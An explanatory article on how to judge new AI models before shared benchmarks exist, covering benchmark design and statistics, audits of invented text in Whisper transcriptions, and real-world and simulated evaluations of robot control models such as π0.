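# Judging New AI Models Before Shared Benchmarks Exist

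## What a benchmark is and why new kinds of models often lack one

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which different people use to compare models. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of grade-school math word problems, and a model scores a point for each final answer that exactly matches the correct one. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with a metric, and adds that a research community has to adopt the pairing as its common framework. New kinds of models often lack that common framework. A developer can write tasks, run its own model on them and count the successes on the day of release, but until other people run the same tasks on other models, nobody can tell whether the new model is better than existing ones.

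Speech transcription can illustrate the other terms. A reference answer is the measured or agreed correct result that testers score a model's output against. For a recorded phone call, it is a transcript made by a careful human listener. A summary metric is one number, usually an average, that represents performance over many test cases, such as the share of words a transcription model gets wrong across a thousand recordings. A baseline is a simple method whose score shows how well people can do without the new model, such as an older dictation program run on the same recordings.

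Held-out data are test cases that developers keep away from the model during training, such as recordings made after training ended. Contamination is the presence of test cases, or close copies of them, in the training data. If a model trained on a podcast and its published transcript, that podcast is no longer a fair test. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. Even a large set of studio audiobook recordings would be a poor test of accuracy on hospital wards. In an independent evaluation, people who did not make the model design or run the test, as when university researchers audit a company's transcription service. Without one, readers have only a developer-reported score, which the model's developer measured and published. Wohnig and colleagues point out that developers can pick the subsets of tasks on which their model does well, so even a missing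 score may be informative.

### Building an evaluation suite

An evaluation suite is a set of benchmarks or tests that people run together to measure different qualities of one kind of model. A suite for transcription models might test them on clear speech, accented speech, speech in noisy rooms and long silences. Its builders have to define each quality, sample tasks, obtain reference answers, choose metrics and baselines, hide the test data, measure the noise in the scores and publish the testing software. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from language models, because they have hundreds of benchmarks to examine.

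*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 articles that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They were drawn from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened the titles and abstracts and left 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. For each article, the reviewers filled in a long questionnaire on what quality the benchmark was meant to measure, where the tasks came from, how the authors scored the answers and what they claimed. The reviewers agreed only moderately. On 46 articles that two people coded separately, the average kappa was 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the review's percentages are approximate. The review also leaves out tests of audio and video, and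 benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Nearly every article had at least one weakness. Bean and colleagues used these findings to make eight recommendations for test builders: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, make the tasks representative, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models with statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's construct validity. They attach a checklist to each recommendation and accept that few benchmarks will meet every item.

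A benchmark needs to define the quality it measures. "Good at transcription" could mean few wrong words, no wrong drug names, or no invented sentences, and a different model might do best on each. Of the benchmarks in the review, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were for. Roughly half of those definitions were contested, often because they relied on words such as "harmlessness" that researchers use in several senses. In 61.2% of cases the quality combined several smaller abilities, which Bean and colleagues advise measuring separately. They also warn that a benchmark can test abilities it wasn't meant to. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a structured data format such as JSON, so a model could get the answer right and still lose the point for a misplaced bracket. A builder can distinguish formatting errors from wrong answers by testing formatting alone or allowing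 retries.

A test set is a sample from a much larger space of possible tasks, and a model's score generalizes to that space only if the sample resembles it. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from datasets that happened to be at hand, and at least 27% did so in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and fewer than one in ten consisted of complete real-world tasks. They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show how well a model handles awkward numbers.

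Errors in a benchmark's reference answers do the most damage, because correct answers are then marked wrong. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. Once the best models score above 90%, errors of that size are as large as the differences between their scores.

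Expert review does not always catch such faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each built from a real issue report in an open-source project. A model passes if its repair satisfies a set of automated tests, which serve as the reference answer. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. Eighteen months later the company stopped using it, for reasons given in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had re-reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model could not solve consistently, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features it left out. The auditors picked problems that the model often failed,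 so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, but it still means about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, without counting any faults in the other 362.

Metrics are usually a compromise between what is easy to score and what resembles real use. Exact matching, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, appeared in 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, human ratings in 13.0%, and scoring by another language model in 17.1%. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but people seldom ask a model questions in that form. Only some of the articles, 32.4%, compared the models with human performance. A score is hard to interpret without such a baseline. For example, a model that gets 92% of words right is less impressive if free dictation software gets 91%.

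Hiding the test data protects against contamination. The problems and solutions in SWE-bench Verified were public, so models could have memorised them. In the audit, OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three others (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every problem, for up to 15 rounds each, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorised. For some of the problems, all three could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem text. Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case from the problem's identification code alone. GSM8K was also public, and Bean and colleagues note that models' scores fell significantly when other researchers wrote fresh questions of the same kind.

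However, the owner of a private test decides who may take it, which items it contains and how to score them, and Wohnig and colleagues object that outsiders then have to trust the owner to be fair. They propose a compromise in which owners keep questions secret until testing, retire some after every round and publish the retired ones for inspection.

Measuring the noise means working out how far a score might move if somebody repeated the test with new tasks of the same kind. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. For a success rate the basic calculation is short. If a model succeeds in a share p of n independent trials, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

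√( p(1 − p) / n )

With 20 trials and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.112, or 11 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 28% to 72%. Twenty trials is a realistic number when a person has to reset a robot's workspace by hand after each one. If a rival model succeeds in 15 of its 20 trials, it leads by 25 points. The standard error of that difference is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared standard errors, or 15 points. The lead is less than twice that, so it could be luck. The standard error falls only with the square root of the number of trials, so reducing it from 11 points to 2.5 takes 400 trials.

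The formula also fails on small tests, where developers would most like to use it. If a model succeeds in all 20 trials, p = 1 and the standard error comes out as zero, as if the result were certain. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small tests with known true success rates and found that the formula's intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The researchers recommend using either the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian interval, both of which take a few lines of code. Questions also often come in clusters, such as ten about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may miss all ten, so the test holds less information than the number of questions suggests.

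When a run of trials has no failures, an older rule of thumb gives an upper limit on the true failure rate. If that rate is f, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives approximately 3/n. With 95% confidence, 300 clean trials therefore rule out only failure rates above 1%, and 20 clean trials rule out only rates above about 15%. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975. The limit holds only for conditions like those of the trials, so 300 clean recordings from a quiet office put no limit on the failure rate in a busy corridor.

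The last step is to publish the harness, which is the software and settings testers use to give a model its tasks and score its answers. In the original GSM8K tests, the model could use a calculator. A tester who leaves the calculator out is in effect running a different benchmark under the same name, and Bean and colleagues would prefer that the benchmark include one. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench, the predecessor of the Verified set, could fail because of the tester's operating system or Python version. Two laboratories could then report different scores for the same model, and nobody could find out why unless both had published their settings.

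### Rare failures inside an average

A suite can follow all of these steps and still mislead readers who look only at its summary metric. The standard metric in speech transcription is the word error rate, which is the number of words a model substitutes, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript.

A speech recognition model that makes 5,000 errors on a test of 1,000 recordings, with 100,000 words in all, has a word error rate of 5%. Most of these errors are small slips, such as a dropped article or a misheard ending. If the model also invents an eight-word sentence in each of ten recordings, the 80 inserted words raise the rate to only 5.08%, although one recording in a hundred now contains a sentence that nobody spoke. The increase is about the size of the statistical noise, since the standard error would be 0.07 points even if every word were an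 independent trial. A competitor with ten such sentences and 4,900 small slips would score 4.98% and rank ahead of a model with 5,000 slips and no invented sentences. Spot checks could also miss the problem, since someone who listened to 100 randomly chosen recordings would have about a one-in-three chance of hearing none of the ten that contain invented sentences.

The 1% in this example is close to what outside researchers found in Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022, along with experiments in which it outperformed its competitors. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024), OpenAI promoted the model as having near "human level robustness and accuracy", but more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers said in interviews that it was prone to making up text.

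*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large external audit of Whisper. The team used recordings from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain injury, and with a control group who do not have it. They cut nearly 40 hours of speech into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change from run to run, so they picked out segments where the two transcripts differed and were longer than the reference transcript, then checked them by hand. For one speaker who mentioned bread and peanut butter, the first transcript added a mixing bowl of softened butter and the second added an egg wash.

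Koenecke and colleagues confirmed that 187 segments, or 1.4%, contained text Whisper had invented. The rest of the transcription in these segments was often highly accurate, so an average over words would not have exposed the inventions. Of the transcripts with inventions, 38% contained something they classed as harmful, such as violence, made-up names and illnesses, or phrases that imitate a broadcaster. Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia than for the control group (1.7% against 1.2%), probably because they paused more. On average, 41% of the duration of their recordings contained no detectable speech, against 15% for the control group. These counts are probably too low, because the method would miss a sentence that Whisper invented identically both times.

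When the audit team reran the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated the service, only 12 still produced inventions, so the fault was partly fixable once someone had measured it. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented nothing comparable on the same segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was at that time specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, which made the test harder for Whisper than for the other services.

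Later audits found the same fault across the industry. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) ran 20 speech models on recordings that included court hearings, medical consultations and air traffic control, and used a language model to sort the errors into types. They found that dangerous inventions can occur even when the word error rate is low, and that there can be few inventions when it is high. Inventions were more common the more the recordings differed from clean read speech. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had ten paid listeners mark invented text in seven leading models' transcripts of 3,611 clips from company earnings calls. Three of the models were from Nvidia and four were versions of Whisper. Each model invented text in 21.4% to 43.8% of clips. The team chose clips on which the models disagreed most,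 so these rates do not describe everyday use. Inventions turned up in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, and the error rates of transcripts with and without inventions overlapped so heavily that no cut-off would separate them.

Word error rate can't be calculated for a recording in which nobody speaks, because it would mean dividing by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. Researchers testing Whisper on recordings without speech therefore counted how often it wrote anything at all. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) did this for a range of sounds and durations. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites its figure for the large-v3 version of Whisper as 40.3% of clips. On a different set of clips, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination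 Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88% for the same version and reduced it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran.

The gap between 40% and 87% for one model shows that Whisper has no single invention rate. The rate differs for music, room tone, and long pauses in an interview, so a buyer needs the one that matches the intended use. Rates also vary for newer designs. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) covers two, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, which rarely invented text on one collection of recordings but did so in up to 20% of cases on a noisier one. Some later models may have inherited the problem directly from Whisper, since, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out, the developers of Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper trained them on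 transcripts that Whisper had written.

### Why suites come late

Transcription was a well-established task with an accepted metric, yet no large outside audit of Whisper appeared until 2024. New kinds of models often lack an established task or an accepted metric at first. Researchers give several reasons for the delay, some better supported than others.

People have to agree on what a model is for before they can agree on how to test it. Even for language models, a crowded and well-funded subject, about half the definitions in Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks were contested. A younger field is unlikely to do better. The organisers of the Virtual Cell Challenge, a competition to predict how cells respond to genetic changes, had to fix a task and a scoring rule while biologists were still debating what such a model should do. This evidence is indirect, because the review covers only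 existing benchmarks, not those that disagreement delayed or prevented.

The money and work that reference answers require are better documented. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a test of reading legal contracts, for which law students and experienced attorneys labelled 510 documents at an estimated cost of $2 million. FrontierMath, a set of around 300 research-level mathematics problems, needed more than 60 mathematicians. Islam and colleagues report that their experts spent 118 hours checking questions on machine learning and finance, an average of 24 minutes per question. Even existing reference answers may need to be redone. Barański and colleagues' listeners flagged the official transcripts as wrong so often that an arbitrator rechecked all of them. In the natural sciences, a reference answer may require an experiment, which is slower than any of these tasks.

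Automation can reduce some of the work of building a benchmark. Islam and colleagues had language models write questions from textbooks, writing each solution before its question so that a second model could check each step. In a random sample, experts found errors in 3% of the machine-learning answers and none of the finance answers, lower than the rates for GSM8K and MMLU. But the method relies on textbooks, so it suits subjects whose answers are already settled, and a new kind of model usually appears before the relevant answers are settled.

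Older tests often do not fit what a new model produces. Word error rate, for example, did not account for text that speech models wrote during silence, and it seemed adequate until someone checked the silent stretches. Other older tests fit but are already too easy. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem, which they call saturation, in 60 text benchmarks for language models. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the leaders are too close to tell apart and close to 0 when the differences are clear. Nearly half the benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be.

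Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping the test data private made little difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle whether hiding the data extends a benchmark's life. A high index does not always mean that models have mastered the task. The leading models may be bunched together at a low score, and a new training method can spread them out again.

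Outsiders can only test a model that they can run. Koenecke and colleagues could audit Whisper because OpenAI offered it as an online service that anybody could use, though the service changed between their spring and December runs. Outsiders cannot run a robot model that its developer shows only on video. Closed access plausibly delays shared tests, but the case for this rests on such reasoning and on single examples. The length of the delay in a typical field is unknown.

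The claim about money and credit is weaker still. Wohnig and colleagues write that the machine-learning community gives work on datasets lower status than work on models, and they mention reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach the top of a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. They don't compare budgets or careers to support the point about status, and some evidence points the other way. In Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark articles, the number of articles rose significantly every year, and about half had at least one author from industry. The review itself appeared in a separate track for datasets and benchmarks at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Building tests for language models evidently earns some reward, but a count of language-model papers doesn't show whether the same is true in a field with a few dozen researchers,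 most of whom are building models of their own.

Finally, models change faster than people can build tests. Islam and colleagues assert this without measuring either speed, but the dates of individual projects support it. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified for a year and a half. In the last six months of that period, the best score rose slowly from 74.9% to 80.9%, and the company wondered whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. Human checking also takes time, and developers can release new models before it is finished. Barański and colleagues chose their seven transcription models from a public ranking as it stood on June 1, 2025, and published their annotated results in June 2026, after the developers had had a year to release successors.

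## Robot control models: comparing machines that no two laboratories test alike

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the coaster". Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has been trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. The finished model takes in the latest images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction, and outputs the next few movements. After the robot moves, the cycle repeats with new images until the robot finishes the task or runs out of time.

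Every trial is a long run, a test in which each step builds on the model's own earlier output. If the gripper knocks over a mug three seconds into a trial, the model has to deal with a fallen mug for the rest of it.

The result also depends on the robot, the cameras, the objects and the room. Two laboratories can send the same question to a language model, but they can't easily put the same mug in the same place under the same light. A success rate of 80% in one laboratory may therefore be less impressive than 60% in another. Somebody also has to watch the robot during each trial and put everything back afterwards. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a team that lined up a T-shaped object by hand with 20 set starting positions, then repeated this for every model it compared. Some competitions bring all the models or robots to one site, but they cost so much that organisers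 often hold them only once a year.

### π0 and its independent review

When the robot model π0 (pi-zero) came out in October 2024, the evidence for its quality came from its developer's own tests. The launch post, Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024), describes a model that learned from eight kinds of robot and sends motor commands up to 50 times a second. The company compared it with two models from the academic literature, OpenVLA and Octo, on five tasks: an easy and a hard version of clearing a table, folding a shirt, bagging groceries and taking toast out of a toaster. A complete success scored 1 point and partial success scored a fraction, such as 0.5 for clearing half the objects.

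π0 averaged between 0.75 (toast) and 1.0 (shirt). OpenVLA scored zero on all five tasks, and Octo scored 0.043 on the easy table and zero on the rest. These scores are good evidence that π0 could do the tasks on the company's robots. They are weaker evidence about the rivals, because the company chose the tasks, the robots and the scoring rule. The preparation of a rival also mattered. A version of OpenVLA specialised for one type of arm scored 0.343 on the easy table, where the standard version scored nothing.

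Outsiders could check more once Physical Intelligence released its models. *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, a 2025 review by roboticists at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, covers more than 300 trials in a kitchen. The team used π0-FAST-DROID, a version tuned for a standard research set-up called DROID, which has a single Franka arm, a camera on its wrist and another to the side. They improvised tasks, moved the cameras and objects, and looked for unusual cases in which the model might fail.

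On average, the robot got 42.3% of the way through a task. Its movements were usually sensible. It picked up a transparent bottle, found a toy fish against a colourful board game and carried on when people walked about in the background. But it often failed to complete the task. When it had to pick something up and put it elsewhere, average progress was 38.4%, and only 24% of trials succeeded. With fabric, average progress was 47.0%, and 19.4% of trials succeeded. With coffee machines, average progress was 8%. These results don't contradict the company's scores, since the version, the robot and the tasks all differed, but they do suggest that the launch scores were a poor guide to how the model would perform elsewhere.

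The robot also tended to freeze mid-task. When asked to open a drawer, it grasped the handle and stopped. The team thought this was partly because the model has no memory and chooses each movement from the current images alone. In most training images of a hand on a handle, the robot is standing still, so the most likely next step is to stay still. Staff at Physical Intelligence suggested letting the model occasionally pick a less likely movement, which might get the drawer moving. At other times the model seemed not to recognise the instruction, or it produced a garbled command, which the software treated as an order to stay still.

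The wording of instructions made a large difference. When told to "Close the toilet", a toy one, the robot succeeded 0% of the time, but when told to "Close the white lid of the toilet", it succeeded 100% of the time. A developer who knows which phrases work can honestly report a perfect score on a task that a newcomer can't get the robot to do. When the team typed random letters, the robot picked up marker pens, which make up about a sixth of the objects in its DROID training data.

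The GRASP Lab team call their work a "vibe-check", done to satisfy their own curiosity, and stress that it is not a comprehensive evaluation. Some of their numbers come from very few trials. With the side camera blocked partway through, for instance, the robot succeeded in two trials out of four, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 85%. They also tested only one model, so the review doesn't show whether a rival would have done better. They nevertheless considered 20–50% success on simple tasks a major advance, because until then nobody could download someone else's controller and expect it to do even simple things.

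### From improvised trials to a ranking

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept the improvised tasks but had testers run two models on each one. The testers worked at seven universities, all with the DROID set-up. For each comparison, a central server picked two of seven models at random. Without knowing which models they were, the tester arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran both models one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The tester then gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained why. Conditions had to match only within a pair, so one laboratory could test drawers while another tested towels.

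The 612 comparisons produced a list of wins and losses, which the team turned into a ranking. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies leaderboards of chatbots. It gives each competitor a positive number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose A wins 30 of 40 comparisons with B. The formula matches this 75% win rate if a is three times b. If B wins 20 of 30 comparisons with C, b must be twice c. Setting c to 1 gives strengths of 6, 2 and 1, so A should beat C in 6/7 of comparisons, or about 86%, even though the two have never been compared. Once every pair has been compared, the results rarely fit any set of strengths exactly, so a computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

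The basic model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, but improvised tasks vary. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time on ordinary tasks, but half the tasks are so hard that both fail and the tester effectively picks a winner at random. A's win rate drops to 62.5%, and its estimated strength falls from three times B's to 1.7 times. A model that happened to meet its rivals on easier tasks would look stronger than it should. Atreya and colleagues therefore sorted the comparisons into hidden groups of tasks, each with its own difficulty, and let each model be better or worse at particular groups. Their software estimates the groups, their difficulty and each model's performance from the preferences alone.

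To check the ranking, testers ran the other five models on the same task after each comparison, for 4,284 runs in all, and the team ranked the models by average progress. The ranking from paired trials agreed with this reference ranking better than the one from a conventional test, in which every model attempts the same 17 tasks for a total of 44 runs. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. However, the paired trials had an advantage over the conventional test because the reference ranking came from the same scenes they did.

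The strongest model was π0-FAST-DROID, the version that the Pennsylvania team had reviewed. Three of the RoboArena researchers (Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine) had also helped to create π0, so it was important that testers were blinded and saw only each model's network address. All seven models were developed from either π0 or PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, so the ranking left out most of the field.

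In 11% of comparisons, the tester's preference did not match the progress scores. For example, two models moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one did it on the first attempt and the other dropped the mouse on the way. A buyer would probably care about that difference, but a success rate would not show it. Because testers choose their own tasks, they rarely change only the camera angle or only the position of an object, which makes it hard to find out why a model fails. The results also apply to just one type of robot.

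### Four robots and 124 sites

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended paired testing to four robots: the SO-101, a cheap single arm; the Franka arm; Bimanual-YAM, a pair of arms; and the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid. It reports 5,699 comparisons made between September 17 and October 28, 2026, at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. The project hired up to 30 full-time operators. The team tested five vision-language-action models and three general AI models with no special training for robots: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The general models received the camera images and moved the robot by sending target positions for its joints.

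In the project's Open Track, testers invented tasks and compared two models without knowing their names, much as in RoboArena. The ranking method treats each task as an opponent. A model of strength a completes a task of difficulty d with probability a/(a + d), which is one half when a and d are equal. The estimated difficulty of a task starts from the testers' rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, then rises if both models fail and falls if both succeed.

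The general models did surprisingly well against the specialised ones. In 901 comparisons, the general model made more progress in 394, the specialised one in 265, and they tied in 242. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 finished 12.1 percentage points of progress ahead of its opponents, GPT-6 Astra finished 11.0 points ahead, and Grok 4.7 finished 7.5 points behind.

But even the winners usually failed to finish their tasks. The team sorted the tasks into six categories, such as stacking or opening and closing, and no model succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any category. The success rate fell from 30.7% on the easiest tasks (rated 1 to 4) to 0.4% on the hardest (9 and 10). MolmoAct2 had the best relative score of the five specialised models in every category, yet it completed only 6% to 13% of its tasks. Readers could not see this from a ranking alone, because a ranking shows which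 model is better but not whether either is useful.

MolmoAct2's lead also warrants some caution. Several of the RoboColosseum researchers, including Jiafei Duan and Dieter Fox, helped make it. The Bimanual-YAM set-up copies MolmoAct2's. For the Open Track, the specialised models learned to control that robot and the SO-101 from MolmoAct2's datasets. Blind testing stops testers from favouring a model, but it can't remove an advantage that comes from the equipment or the training data.

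The project's Fine-tune Track measured how well the five specialised models learned new tasks. Each model received the same 100 demonstrations of a task, and operators then ran it 25 times. There were five tasks for each robot. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the models on each robot by average progress:

| Model | SO-101 | Franka | Bimanual-YAM | G1 humanoid | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
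| π0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| MolmoAct2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| G0.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 16 |

Kendall's W measures how far several rankings agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). If the models had ranked in the same order on all four robots, the sums in the last column would be 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and their squared distances from the average of 12 would total 160. The actual sums give a total of 38, so W is 38/160, or about 0.24.

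Four rankings drawn at random would have an average W of 0.25, so a model's rank on one robot did not help predict its rank on the others. Much of the disagreement comes from the humanoid. Without it, W rises to 0.51, compared with an average of 0.33 for three random rankings, but with only five models the difference could still be chance. The tasks also differed between robots, and may explain as much of the disagreement as the robots themselves. The choice of task could reverse the result even on a single robot. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never got a marker into its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker 88% of the time.

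The order also changed between the two tracks. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five specialised models in the Open Track but first after fine-tuning, when it completed 84% of its trials. G0.5 went from second to last. Of the ten pairs of models, only three kept the same order in both tracks on the Franka arm, four on the SO-101 and six on Bimanual-YAM. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the tracks used different tasks, different starting versions of the models and different ranking methods, so fine-tuning may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, a buyer who plans to train a model on their own task can't rely on a ranking of models that haven't been trained on it.

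On the humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks, which included folding a towel and loading a washing machine. All five models would have tied at zero on success rate, but partial credit could still separate them, with average progress ranging from 13.3% for G0.5 to 23.2% for LingBot-VLA v2. However, the credit came in coarse steps. Putting a plate in a rack had five steps worth 20% each: walking forward, picking up the plate, switching hands, turning around and placing the plate. A robot that only walked forward would score about as well as the average model. In another task, hanging keys on a hook, walking forward earned a sixth of the credit even though, according to the task description, the robot doesn't need to walk. The differences in progress are real, but they may have little to do with how close each model is to being useful.

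To measure the reliability of the Open Track ranking, the team also split the sites at random into two halves and ranked the models separately in each. The halves agreed on the order of about 85% of model pairs on the Franka arm and Bimanual-YAM, but 59% on the SO-101, where chance would give 50%. Matching 90% of the final order took about 1,123 randomly chosen comparisons, and matching 95% took about 4,755, most of the data. Choosing the most uncertain pairs to test next reduced the number for 90% to 400–500, still several times the 100 that seemed sufficient in RoboArena, which had one type of robot and fewer models.

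### Two weeks in a factory

Factories need a robot to do one job thousands of times rather than attempt many different jobs once each. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to use π0.5 at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to take from a pile a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable, put it into a cardboard box beside the product, and make sure that nothing stuck up so that the box could close flat.

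The team first practised in a laboratory, where they recorded about 900 demonstrations. They then had roughly two weeks on the factory floor, where they recorded another 2,535, lasting about ten hours in total. They made the job easier with extra lights and fixtures that held the box and bin in place. They also trained in stages, starting with fewer bags in convenient positions, and required at least 70% success before moving to a harder stage. In the last stage, the bags lay in dense, jumbled piles, as in production.

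For the final test, the robot worked through bins of 30 bags, with one minute for each bag. The team write that the success rates "did not meet expectations" and publish a breakdown of the failures instead of the rates. An attempt could fail in more than one way. In the two bins without simplifications, 65% of failed attempts left some of the bag's contents on top of the product, 23% picked up more than one bag, and 15% didn't push the bag fully into the box. These percentages would fit 13 failures in each bin, which would mean a success rate of about 57%. They would also fit 26 failures in each bin.

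This breakdown was more useful to the engineers than a success rate, because it showed them what to fix. Many failures began when a camera had a poor view of the bag, and the team suggest using the second arm's camera as well. The lack of memory that made π0 freeze at the drawer caused trouble here too. A human packer shakes the bag to settle the contents, but a model without memory can't easily learn a repeated movement, so the engineers had to design a way of packing without shaking.

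The test was also easier than real production. After every attempt, successful or not, somebody removed the bag, so one failure couldn't affect the next. On a packing line, a dropped bag stays where it fell until a person or the robot deals with it. The study covers one task in one factory, and better cameras or more training might have changed the result. Still, a company that had seen only π0.5's laboratory scores could not have predicted which of these problems it would meet.

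### Simulation as the cheaper test

In simulation, nobody has to reset the table between attempts, and a computer can repeat the same scene exactly for every model. *vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for one simulated test of 2,000 attempts from about 14 hours to 18 minutes by running many copies side by side. Simulated benchmarks have existed for years, but developers seldom use the same ones. Choi and colleagues had an AI agent collect results from 1,704 papers, and a person checked every entry. Of the about 509 models they found, 81% had results on only one of 17 simulated benchmarks, and 6% had results on three or more.

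Even on a shared benchmark, a model's score can depend heavily on the harness. While setting up six published models, Choi and colleagues found that a single wrong setting, often one missing from the paper, could ruin a result. When they gave the X-VLA model the wrong source of information about the robot's own position, its success rate on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, fell from 97.8% to 42%. A different way of calculating rotations reduced another model's score on LIBERO's longer tasks from 95% to 56%. Confusing target positions with changes in position led to a score of 0%. After matching the original settings, the team reproduced most of the developers' published scores, and the largest shortfall was 8 points. Comparisons between models carry more risk, because a developer could set up a rival's model carelessly and report 42% for it in good faith.

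LIBERO scores also leave little room to tell models apart. In Choi and colleagues' runs, five of the six models scored between 94.7% and 97.7%. According to *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), developers train models for LIBERO on simulated scenes nearly identical to the test scenes. A model can therefore do well on the test cases, which are held out only in name, without being able to handle anything new.

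RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, is NVIDIA's attempt to avoid this. Yang and colleagues tested only models that had learned to control the robot from real recordings, so the models could not have trained in the simulator. π0.5, which scored 97.7% on LIBERO, completed 28.0% of attempts, the best result of the five models in the paper. The original π0 completed 5.0%. The simulator also logs mistakes that don't show up in a success rate. In one run, the robot completed its task but also put an orange in the bin, which was not part of the task.

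A simulated score is useful only if it predicts what happens on a real robot. On its public leaderboard, NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's, which is encouraging because RoboArena's results come from blind testers in real rooms. But the correlation is between rankings, so a model that scores 28% in simulation will not necessarily succeed 28% of the time in a kitchen. The correlation may also not hold for new kinds of models. By early December 2026, fourteen entries were ahead of π0.5 on the leaderboard, and the leader, AMP1, was at 86.0%. Those models would have to be tested on real robots to find out whether their order is right. NVIDIA had paused new submissions while it revised the process.

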